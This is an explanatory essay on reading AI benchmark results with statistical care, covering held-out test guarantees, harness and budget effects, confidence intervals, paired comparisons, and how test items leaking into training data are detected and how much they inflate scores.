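# Which pitfalls of fitted statistical models carry over to reading AI evaluation results

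## What a held-out test guarantees and what an AI evaluation consists of

AI developers and independent testers measure an AI system by giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and publishing the share of tasks it gets right. The practice comes from statistics and machine learning, where researchers have long checked a fitted model by testing it on data held out from the fitting. They have learned that such checks can mislead when held-out data leaks into the data used for fitting, when researchers pick or adjust a model until it suits one particular test, or when a model relies on a correlation that does not hold elsewhere. The published scores of frontier AI systems, the most capable of their day, look much like the scores of fitted models. Whether the same warnings apply to them depends on what a held-out test guarantees and how closely an AI evaluation resembles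 one.

### Fitting a model and testing it

A fitted model is a formula with adjustable numbers, which a computer sets so that the formula's outputs agree with known examples. A standard teaching case is MNIST, a 1998 collection of images of handwritten digits, each with 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 brightness values. A linear classifier, one of the simplest models for recognizing the digits, has one weight for each combination of pixel and digit from 0 to 9, or 7,840 weights in total. For each digit, it multiplies every pixel's brightness by the corresponding weight and adds up the results, then picks the digit with the highest total. Fitting, or training, means adjusting the weights until the model names as many of the 60,000 training images correctly as possible.

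People want a digit reader for images that nobody has labelled yet. Success on the training images is of little interest in itself, because we already know the right answers there. As course notes from Duke University put it, "What is the point of estimating the answer again?" Training accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy on new images. A model that stored all 60,000 training images with their labels and guessed at random on anything else would score 100% on the training images and about 10% on new ones. This is an extreme case of overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its examples that do not recur. A model that fits too little does badly even on its own training data, so its makers notice. Training performance alone cannot reveal overfitting, as *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) explains, which is why standard practice sets some data aside.

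The held-out test set is the part of the data kept out of training and used only to estimate how a model does on new cases. MNIST's has 10,000 images. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, the leaderboard that one of MNIST's creators maintained showed a linear classifier misreading 12.0% of the test images in February 1999, while the best neural network misread 0.7%. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had by then adopted the method too. In the 1960s it had funded machine vision and translation projects that promised much and produced little. In the late 1980s, as Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, it adopted a scheme in which researchers received public training data and had to show results on data their models had not seen.

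### The guarantee for one model

The linear classifier's 12.0% is a fact about 10,000 particular images. What one wants to know is the error rate over all the digits of that kind it might ever meet, which statisticians call the population. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the first quantity the empirical error and the second the expected error:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here f is the model, xᵢ is a test item, yᵢ is its correct answer and n is the number of items. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over the whole population. Accuracy is one minus error, so the gap between sample and population is the same size for both.

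A result from probability theory, Hoeffding's inequality, limits that gap. Each test item is like the toss of a coin that lands heads as often as the model is right in the population. A lucky run of tosses can flatter the model, but long runs of luck are rare. If the model is fixed before anyone draws the items, the chance of a gap of ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting that chance equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the form that Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) teach in their lecture notes. With probability at least 1 − δ,

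|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ sqrt( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For a test of 500 items and δ = 0.05, ln(40) is about 3.69, dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00369, and the square root is 0.061, or 6.1 percentage points. A model that scores 80% on such a test gets an interval from 73.9% to 86.1%, and intervals made this way contain the true accuracy in at least 95 tests out of 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The margin is 13.6 points with 100 items, 3.0 with 2,000, and 1.4 with MNIST's 10,000, and getting it down to one point takes roughly 18,400. The bound is conservative because it has to hold whatever the true accuracy is, and typical errors are smaller.

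The formula includes nothing about the model, so it is the same whether the model has 7,840 weights or a trillion, and however it was trained. This makes the held-out test attractive for systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

### Three conditions, and the pitfall that breaks each

The guarantee holds only if the test items were unseen in training, whoever chose the model did so without reference to those items, and the items are independent draws from the cases the reader cares about. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the conditions slightly differently, requiring that the evaluation data be independent of the models, that the items be independent draws from a single distribution, and that there be enough of them. The formula already includes the number of items as n. Independence from the model is split into two conditions here because it can fail during training or later,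 when people choose among the trained models.

Leakage breaks the requirement that the test items be unseen. Suppose that 100 of the 500 test digits were in the memorising model's training data. It gets those 100 right, guesses about 40 of the other 400 correctly, and scores 28%. Its accuracy on new digits is still 10%. The 18-point gap exceeds the bound of 6.1 points, and a longer test would not shrink it if the same share of items leaked.

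A model can also become dependent on the test even if no test item enters its training data. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied machine-learning competitions, where an entrant submits a model, sees its score, changes the model and submits again. The scores carry information about the hidden answers, so each later model depends partly on those answers. Hoeffding's bound requires a model fixed independently of the sample. Once earlier scores guide the design, Blum and Hardt write, "we may no longer apply Hoeffding's bound". The result is usually called overfitting to the test set.

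The word "overfitting" covers two faults, and a held-out test reveals only one of them. When a model has overfitted its training data, a clean test exposes the fault, as when the memorising model's score falls from 100% to 10%. When people have tuned a model to the test set, the test score is itself wrong, and only new items can reveal this. *Datasets* quotes a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart that contrasts "testing on the training data" with "training on the testing data" and warns that the latter "often escapes attention until new test samples are obtained". A later textbook recommends keeping the test set in a vault until the analysis is over. Hardly anyone does this, and popular test sets go through tens of thousands of evaluations, though image benchmarks have held up better than the theory gave reason to expect.

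Spurious correlation breaks the requirement that the items come from the cases the reader cares about. *Datasets* retells an old and probably invented story in which a classifier learned to tell Russian tanks from American ones with high accuracy, but every picture of a Russian tank came from one overcast day and every picture of an American tank from one bright day. The bound still holds for further photographs from the same two days, and the classifier would do well on them. But the classifier was meant to work on other days too. A held-out set taken from the same photographs would have the same weather in it, so an ordinary clean test would not catch the problem.

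A milder example comes from the data used to build MNIST. In the original data, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the training digits came from census employees and the test digits from high-school students. A good score on new digits from employees would be evidence that a model can read employees' handwriting, but would not show whether it can read students' handwriting. MNIST's creators mixed the two sources before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test measures performance on the mixture.

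### What happens in a frontier evaluation

A benchmark like MNIST supplies both the training data and the test data. In a frontier evaluation, the benchmark usually supplies only the test. The developer has already trained the model on data it chose, for general use rather than for any one task.

Training a language model has two main stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a system that follows instructions and solves problems. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a program, a person or another model rates the attempts. An algorithm then changes the model's weights to make highly rated kinds of output more likely.

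Outsiders see little of the data behind either stage. *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems concludes that when testers run a benchmark, they neither know nor control what the model saw in training.

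A harness then runs the finished model on the benchmark. The harness is the software that supplies the model's prompts and tools, controls its network access, and limits its time and tokens. For a question with a short answer, the harness does little more than send the prompt and collect the reply. It does much more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of real issues from popular Python projects. For each issue, the harness gives the model a description of the fault and a copy of the code. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands, and the harness returns the output of each command, until the model stops or reaches a limit.

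A grader then decides whether the answer is correct. On SWE-bench Verified, the grader is the project's own test suite, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is fast and repeatable but can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A model can judge free text, but its verdicts vary from run to run and need to be calibrated against human verdicts. Human grading is the standard for the other two, but it is slow and expensive. Anthropic reports that on one flight-booking task, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the grader marked it as a failure.

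### A model, a harness and a budget

A published score therefore reflects a model, a harness and a budget together, although headline writers usually credit the model alone. Anthropic writes that evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together". Its engineers found that harness design substantially affected long coding jobs, and for one project Anthropic settled on three agents to plan, write and evaluate the software.

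Two models with the same weights can score differently on an evaluation. The June 2026 models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic says the two score about the same when the safeguards do not trigger. When they do, Fable 5 scores about the same as a different model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The budget covers how long the model may reason, how many tokens it may use and how many attempts it gets. A larger budget usually improves results, but not always. Two days after publishing its system card, Anthropic corrected it to say that Fable 5 had done best on one business simulation at "high" effort, not "max". The number of attempts matters even more. A model that succeeds at a task in 75% of independent tries can also correctly be reported as scoring 98% if one success in three tries is enough, or 42% if all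 three must succeed.

Because the harness is part of what the score measures, people can tune it to the test as well. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore recommends that evaluators split the benchmark. The Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests that evaluators first look at a handful of items, then adjust prompts and settings on 70–80% of the benchmark and compute the reported score on the remaining 20–30%. With 500 items, this leaves only 100 to 150 for the final score, which widens the margin given by the Hoeffding bound from 6.1 points to between 11 and 14.

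Developers publish many of the scores, in system cards and launch announcements, after choosing the harness and the budget. Third parties publish others. In July 2026 NIST (2026) announced a programme that tests volunteered models on hidden data in a closed environment, to reduce the risk that test data end up in a model's training data. This comes close to the classical held-out test, with an outside body holding the data.

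Even with a clean score, it can be unclear which population of questions the score represents. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model of benchmark results for NIST in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the fixed questions of one benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider universe of similar questions. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The Hoeffding margin applies to generalized accuracy and assumes that the benchmark's questions are a fair sample of that wider universe.

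Many readers care about real work, which is a different universe of tasks again. Researchers at Princeton University evaluated 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, and their results agreed with a growing number of field reports of a gap between agents' benchmark scores and their performance in use. They call the findings preliminary, and the set of benchmarks was small. A claim about a general ability such as reasoning goes further still and depends on construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure.

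### Three possible verdicts

A warning about fitted models applies equally to AI scores if the same condition fails in the same way. The same evidence then reveals the fault in both a handwritten-digit classifier and a frontier AI system, and the same textbook correction applies to both.

A pitfall carries over in altered form if the same condition fails but something about frontier systems changes how it fails, what evidence an outsider can get, or what would fix the problem. The warning still holds, but a reader who applies the textbook check unchanged could reach the wrong conclusion.

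A problem in AI evaluation has no counterpart in ordinary model fitting if it depends on something that an ordinary fitted model does not have or cannot do. One way to check is to restate the problem for the digit reader, which receives 784 brightness values and returns a digit. If the restated problem makes no sense, no warning from the statistics of fitted models could have carried over.

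## Establishing what was run and how precise the score is

A score depends on the harness and budget as well as the model, so a reader first needs to know which harness, budget and model produced it. The next question is how much the score depends on luck with the test items.

### How far the configuration moves a score

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured the effect of the token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with one shared harness. Each model made ten independent attempts at every task and could submit several answers per attempt. The harness told the model whether each answer was correct in only five of the ten attempts. The researchers compared success at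 each benchmark's usual token budget with success at a much larger one.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget per attempt (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
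| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains have a reported spread of 10 to 11 points, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The usual budgets were already generous on the two software benchmarks, and on HealthBench even a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early while the later ones generally kept improving, so a comparison at a small budget can understate the progress between generations.

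Some of the gain comes from letting the models answer again, since the researchers credited an attempt if any of its submissions was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback from the harness on whether the answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. The higher figure is a fair guide to real use only where something can check the answer, such as a test suite or a proof checker. The score also depends on how the budget is divided. The models solved 41.7% of the exam questions on average when they spent the whole budget for a question on one long attempt, while at least one attempt succeeded on 60.6% when they split it over ten shorter ones.

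Reasoning effort is a separate setting, which McFadyen and colleagues kept high throughout. They also capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call, where accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks.

A benchmark's harness can also change while its name stays the same. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents the research institute's own runs of that benchmark, Epoch overhauled its harness, computing environments and token limits on 12 February 2026 and tested key models again. Performance improved "significantly", but Epoch gives no before-and-after figures. Its default chart now leaves out the older results, and a reader who compared an old Epoch score with a new one would mistake some of the gain from the upgrade for progress in the models. Evaluators also differ in how many of the benchmark's 500 tasks they run. Epoch runs 484, whereas OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5.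 This difference seems to matter little, since dropping the 16 tasks Epoch excludes would move GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8% on another leaderboard.

Other comparisons do measure how much the harness changes a score. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Epoch's finding that switching harnesses moved GPT-5 by up to 11 points on SWE-bench Verified and Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Which harness gives the higher score also depends on the model. In Terminal-Bench 2.1 results published by the data company Snorkel AI, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9% in a harness called Terminus 2 and 65.8% in Google's own Gemini CLI, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower in Terminus 2 (66.1%) than in Anthropic's Claude Code (68.9%). Hardware affects scores too. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026), Anthropic reported a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between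 the setups with the most and the least computing resources. The Terminal-Bench team has since recalibrated time, processor and memory limits by the same method.

Short-answer benchmarks leave less room for this. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI found that most developers' reported scores agreed closely with its own runs. In one exception, Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55% ± 3 over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings.

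Testing an ordinary fitted model involves far fewer choices than an AI evaluation does. The digit reader, for example, has no token budget, tools or number of attempts to set. The old warning that a score belongs to a whole procedure still applies to AI evaluations, but much more of the procedure is chosen after training ends, and those choices can move a score by 10 points or more. An error bar computed from the test items doesn't account for these choices. It describes one model in one configuration, so error bars are of little use for comparing models unless their configurations match.

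### Sampling error in one score

Sampling error itself carries over intact. Evan Miller of Anthropic, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from the same assumption as the Hoeffding bound, that a benchmark's items are random draws from a larger population. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on one such sample and the accuracy in the population. For items marked right or wrong it is

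SE = sqrt( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share correct and n the number of items. A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from 76.5% to 83.5%. This is narrower than the Hoeffding interval of 73.9% to 86.1%, because it uses the observed score and assumes that sampling errors follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. As with the Hoeffding bound, the kind of model makes no difference: a digit classifier with 400 correct answers out of 500 gets the same interval.

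The normal curve is a poor approximation on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The problem is clearest for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model solves all 15 problems of a mathematics competition, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and shows no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that stays between 0% and 100%. For 15 out of 15, Wilson's formula gives 80% to 100%. For 400 out of 500, it gives 76.3% to 83.3%, almost the same as the normal approximation.

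Many publications give no error bars, and those that do may not define them. The essay *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test. Defining error bars matters because a bar of one standard error is about half as wide as a 95% confidence interval.

### Items that share a source

The simple formula assumes independent items. In DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, about 9,600 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions at once. Clustered standard errors, which Miller borrows from the social sciences, allow for this by adding a term for items that succeed or fail together:

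SE(clustered) = sqrt( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items from the same source, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum runs over all such ordered pairs. With Anthropic's models, the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

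A quick correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation of about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of a school mathematics question from one template. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the factor is 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much precision as 13 independent ones. In Qiu's repeated draws, 95% intervals calculated without accounting for the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

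Coding tasks from the same repository are much less correlated. Across 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found a median correlation of 0.034. But the benchmark draws its 500 tasks from only 12 repositories, and even a weak correlation can noticeably increase the standard error when groups are large. If the tasks were spread evenly, at about 42 per repository, the factor would be 2.4 and the standard error of an 80% score would rise from 1.8 to 2.8 points. The real spread is uneven, which makes the factor larger. The correction matters to readers who want to know how a model would do on other repositories.

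### Repeated runs

A language model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 task attempts on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model always choose its most likely next token.

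Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but not the luck of which items the benchmark contains. Miller separates the two:

Var(score) = ( Var(x) + E[σ²] / K ) / n

Here x is the model's chance of solving an item, σ² is the variance from run to run on that item, and K is the number of runs. If x is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. A second run then cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. An error bar based only on repeated runs is therefore too narrow for any claim about new items. Reporting the best run instead of the average adds an upward bias, which needs a separate correction.

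### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose two models score 80% and 78% on the same 500 items. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is sqrt(1.79² + 1.85²), or 2.6 points, so the 2-point lead could easily be due to chance.

This throws information away, because an item that both models solve, or both fail, cannot favour either. Suppose both models solve 380 items and both fail 90. They disagree on the remaining 30, of which the leader alone solves 20 and its rival alone solves 10. If b and c stand for those two numbers, the paired standard error is

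SE(paired) = sqrt( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n )

With b = 20 and c = 10, this comes to sqrt((0.06 − 0.0004)/500), or 1.1 points. Pairing has more than halved the standard error without extra runs. The lead is still not significant at the 5% level, because the 95% interval, −0.1 to 4.1 points, includes zero. An exact test is stricter. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a fair coin toss, and 30 tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 10 about one time in ten. A split of 21 to 9 would have been significant at the 5% level.

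Most pairs of models disagree more than this. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs and found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. At 80% on 500 items that is 1.8 points, which corresponds to about 80 disagreements. A reader who has only the headline scores can therefore guess that, in this case, a lead needs to be about 3.5 points to be distinguishable from noise.

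Averaging and pairing work best together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant when comparing single runs without pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The number of items still limits how small a difference an evaluation can detect. Miller calculates that an evaluation needs 969 independent items to detect a true difference of 3 points four times out of five, even with no noise between runs and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores.

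### Which leads survive on FrontierMat

Chen, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) used several of these methods in *FrontierMat*, a benchmark of materials research. They wrote 330 multiple-choice problems about the outcomes of real experiments. They computed 95% intervals by drawing 330 problems at random from the set, with repeats, 10,000 times. To compare models, they used paired permutation tests, which estimate how often a gap as large would arise if one randomly swapped the two models' scores on each problem.

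GPT-6-Astra scored 53.7%, with an interval from 48.9% to 58.4%. In the paired test, its leads over two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (47.6%) and GLM-5.3 (45.0%), are significant at the 1% level. Its lead over GPT-6-Sol (51.4%) is not significant at the 5% level, and neither is GPT-6-Sol's 3.8-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 (47.3%) does not differ significantly from either open-weight model. A model that the researchers adapted to materials science themselves scored highest, at 55.4%. That score lies inside GPT-6-Astra's interval, and the researchers describe the two models as matching.

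Chen and colleagues also call the ranking stable, because GPT-6-Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the redrawn sets. This agrees with the test result, although it sounds stronger, because another model came first in the other 3% of sets, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of roughly 0.06. Scores on smaller groups of problems are even less precise. For example, a score near 50% on a category with 24 problems has a standard error of about 10 points.

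The intervals treat all problems as independent, although 65 of them came from 13 partner research groups. Each model ran at its highest available reasoning setting, but their token budgets were unequal. Claude Opus 5.5 typically produced 5,000 tokens per problem, GPT-6-Astra 2,200 and GPT-6-Sol 1,400.

### Why readers need the results for each item

A reader can't calculate a paired standard error from two percentages alone, because it depends on how many items only one of the models solved. If two models score 80% and 78% on the same 500 items, that number could be anywhere from 10 to 210. If it is 10, the higher-scoring model solved everything the other did plus ten more items, and an exact test gives a p-value of 0.002. If it is 210, the standard error is 2.9 points, so the 2-point lead could easily be due to chance. The two percentages also don't show which items failed together, which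 a reader needs to know to account for clustering.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes the general case for publishing the items, test conditions, responses and scores. The researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. Epoch AI already publishes the prompt, response and score for each question in its own evaluations. Other researchers can use such records in ways the publishers did not plan. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, took the code changes from Epoch's published SWE-bench Verified runs and asked maintainers of the projects to review them.

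The main objection to releasing item-level results is that published items can end up in training data. But a developer can keep the questions private and still release what a paired test needs, which is a stable label for each item and whether each model got it right. A cluster correction also needs a label for each item's source. If the developer already reports both models' standard errors, Miller shows that adding the correlation between their item scores is enough to calculate the paired standard error. In the example above, that correlation is 0.82.

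## Checking whether test items were in the training data

An error bar accounts for chance in which test items were chosen, but not for the model having already trained on them. In data mining, this kind of fault is called leakage. Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich (2011), in *Leakage in Data Mining*, defined it as the introduction of information about the target "which should not be legitimately available to mine from". Their simplest example is a model that is given its target as an input, such as one that uses the fact that a day is rainy to predict that it rains that day. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. When they corrected such errors in studies that predict civil wars, complex models did no better than decades-old logistic regression.

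Training-time leakage carries over to frontier AI because it breaks the same requirement that test items be unseen. Kapoor and Narayanan could check how other researchers had divided their data, but nobody outside a frontier developer can inspect the split between its training data and a benchmark. The effect of leakage also varies. The memorising digit reader got every leaked image right, but a question that appeared once among trillions of training tokens may not help a language model at all.

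### How benchmarks get into the training data

Much pre-training text comes from the web, and so do most public benchmarks. Copies of benchmarks turn up in code repositories, papers and forum posts, and the training data may also contain the texts that the questions were based on. A leaked test set is a very small part of the training data. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) reports that the model was pre-trained on 33.5 trillion tokens. The MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems, is about 1.4 million tokens long with solutions, so one copy would make up about one in every 24 million tokens.

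*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination. The training data may contain exact copies of test items, reworded versions with the same meaning, or other questions from the same source as the test. No test item leaks in the third case, so it is better described as training on the test task.

### What each detection method can show

A developer can search its training data for long strings of text that also appear in the benchmark. A match is direct evidence of exposure. But as Singh (2026) notes in *LeakScale*, the search misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders can't run it on a closed dataset.

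Some benchmark makers put a canary string, a long random sequence that occurs nowhere else, in their files. Developers can then drop every document containing the string from their training data, and outsiders can test whether a model can complete it. If it can, its training data included some document with the string, though perhaps not the test questions. A model that can't complete the string may still have been trained on copies of the questions that lacked it.

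Likelihood tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which tend to be higher for text it was trained on. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tried several of these tests on Hubble, a family of paired language models. The two models in a pair were trained on the same text, except that one was also trained on test items from five benchmarks, each appearing up to 256 times. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the best test ranked a leaked item above a clean one only 56% of the time when the leaked item had appeared once in training, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 79% with 16 copies and 100% with 64 or more. A likelihood test can therefore establish heavy leakage but can't rule out light leakage, and post-training can weaken the signal.

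Oren and colleagues (2024) devised a test based on the order of the items. If a benchmark's makers listed the questions in random order, a model that never trained on the file should assign the published order no higher a probability than any other, except by chance. It would rate the published order as more probable than each of 99 random shuffles only one time in 100. The test therefore has a known false-alarm rate, which most detection methods lack. However, it requires access to the model's probabilities, and although it can show that the model trained on the list, it can't show which answers the model learned.

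Another way to check for leakage is to write new problems in the style of a benchmark and compare a model's scores on the two sets, which requires only the model's answers. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 school mathematics problems modeled on GSM8K, a public benchmark with 1,319 test problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while many of the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. At 85% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two test sets of these sizes is 1.4 points, so a drop of less than about 3 points could be chance. A larger drop may come from leakage, from training on similar problems, or from new problems that are slightly harder.

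### How much leakage raises a score

None of these methods measures how the exposure affected the score, which requires leaking test items on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored close to those trained on none, which solved almost no problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum because the models had memorised the text. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, models trained on as many as 316 copies solved at most 0.04% of them.

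Leakage affected the models' probabilities well before it affected their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted this curve for each number of copies R:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

L is the loss on the reference solutions, measured as the average negative log probability the model gives each token. C is the amount of computation used in training, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Without leakage, E is 3.594, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.594), or 2.7%, for each correct token. With 316 leaked copies, E is 0.0347, and the typical probability is 97%. Almost all the models trained with a single copy had a loss below 3.594. If the curve holds, no amount of computation on clean text could achieve that, but models trained with one copy still solved almost no problems.

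Random sampling can easily disrupt the recitation of a long solution. Suppose a model gives each token of a memorised solution a probability of 99%. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so it reproduces the whole solution. At temperature 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it reproduces 100 tokens exactly 37% of the time, and 400 tokens only 2% of the time. In the experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but those of lightly contaminated models by a factor of only about 2. Such a large drop is a sign of memorisation, at least in models this small.

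The effect of leaked test items also depends on how much other text a model is trained on. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained models on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new, loss on the test set fell for clean models but rose for heavily contaminated ones, because the new text diluted the leaked copies. Scores rise with the number of leaked copies and with model size, but Bordt and colleagues (2025) found that leaked items had little or no effect in models trained on far more data than their size calls for, as frontier models usually are. *The Contamination Paradox* explains both results by a model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorising the test items would reduce its training loss). The incentive depends on the leaked items' share of the training data.

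Neither the number of copies of a test set nor the size of the training set is enough to predict the effect of training on test items. For the 344-million-parameter model, 100 copies of the MATH test set came to about 2% of the training tokens. Matching that share of ERNIE's 33.5 trillion tokens would take nearly half a million copies. But ERNIE has 280 billion parameters, about 800 times as many, and can memorise text that makes up a much smaller share of its training data.

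Singh's September 2026 experiment measured the effect in larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. It used 2,048 new families of programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task came with a meaningless key and four possible values, only one of which made the program work. Nothing in the task revealed the correct value, so a model could only guess it or recall it from training. For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the finished model. One was trained on the correct values for half of the families, and the other on those for the remaining half. Each family could therefore serve as its own control, because only one of the two adapters had been trained on its answer.

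Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 points, and all four 95% intervals excluded zero. Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing among four values. If the models guessed whenever they failed to remember, the gains imply that they recalled only 4% to 14% of the answers, although each answer had appeared in 64 training examples. Singh ran the adapters at reduced strength, and a different setting could have produced a different gain. The experiment shows that exposure raises scores, but its figures can't be used to correct for leakage from the web.

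The gains persisted when Singh reworded the tasks (3.21 to 10.31 points) or renamed the tables or fields in them (2.80 to 5.60 points). Schaeffer and colleagues' models failed on reworded problems, but they had to carry over solutions of several hundred tokens. Singh's reworded tasks kept the same key, and a short link between a key and a value is easier to carry over. Chai and colleagues also found that leakage survived rewording. They fine-tuned a Mistral model on leaked items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, showing it each item three times. The model scored 98% in the exact-copy test and 97% in the reworded test, while a clean version scored 29% and 25%. Even when a model passes a rewording test, part of its score may therefore come from leakage.

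### Base models that recite the test

Outsiders can get the most direct evidence that a model saw test items in training by letting it keep writing after it answers a question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR, applies this test to four base models, which have only been pre-trained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, let it continue past its answer up to a length limit, and searched the output for other questions from the same test set. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which had been in the prompt.

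Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the HumanEval programming problems, including the reference programs. In one output it answered problem 66, then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, with the original's misspelling "examble". It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA (school science), 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1% and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%. Baidu describes the released weights as those at the end of pre-training, so the items must have been in the pre-training data. It is not known whether anyone put them there deliberately.

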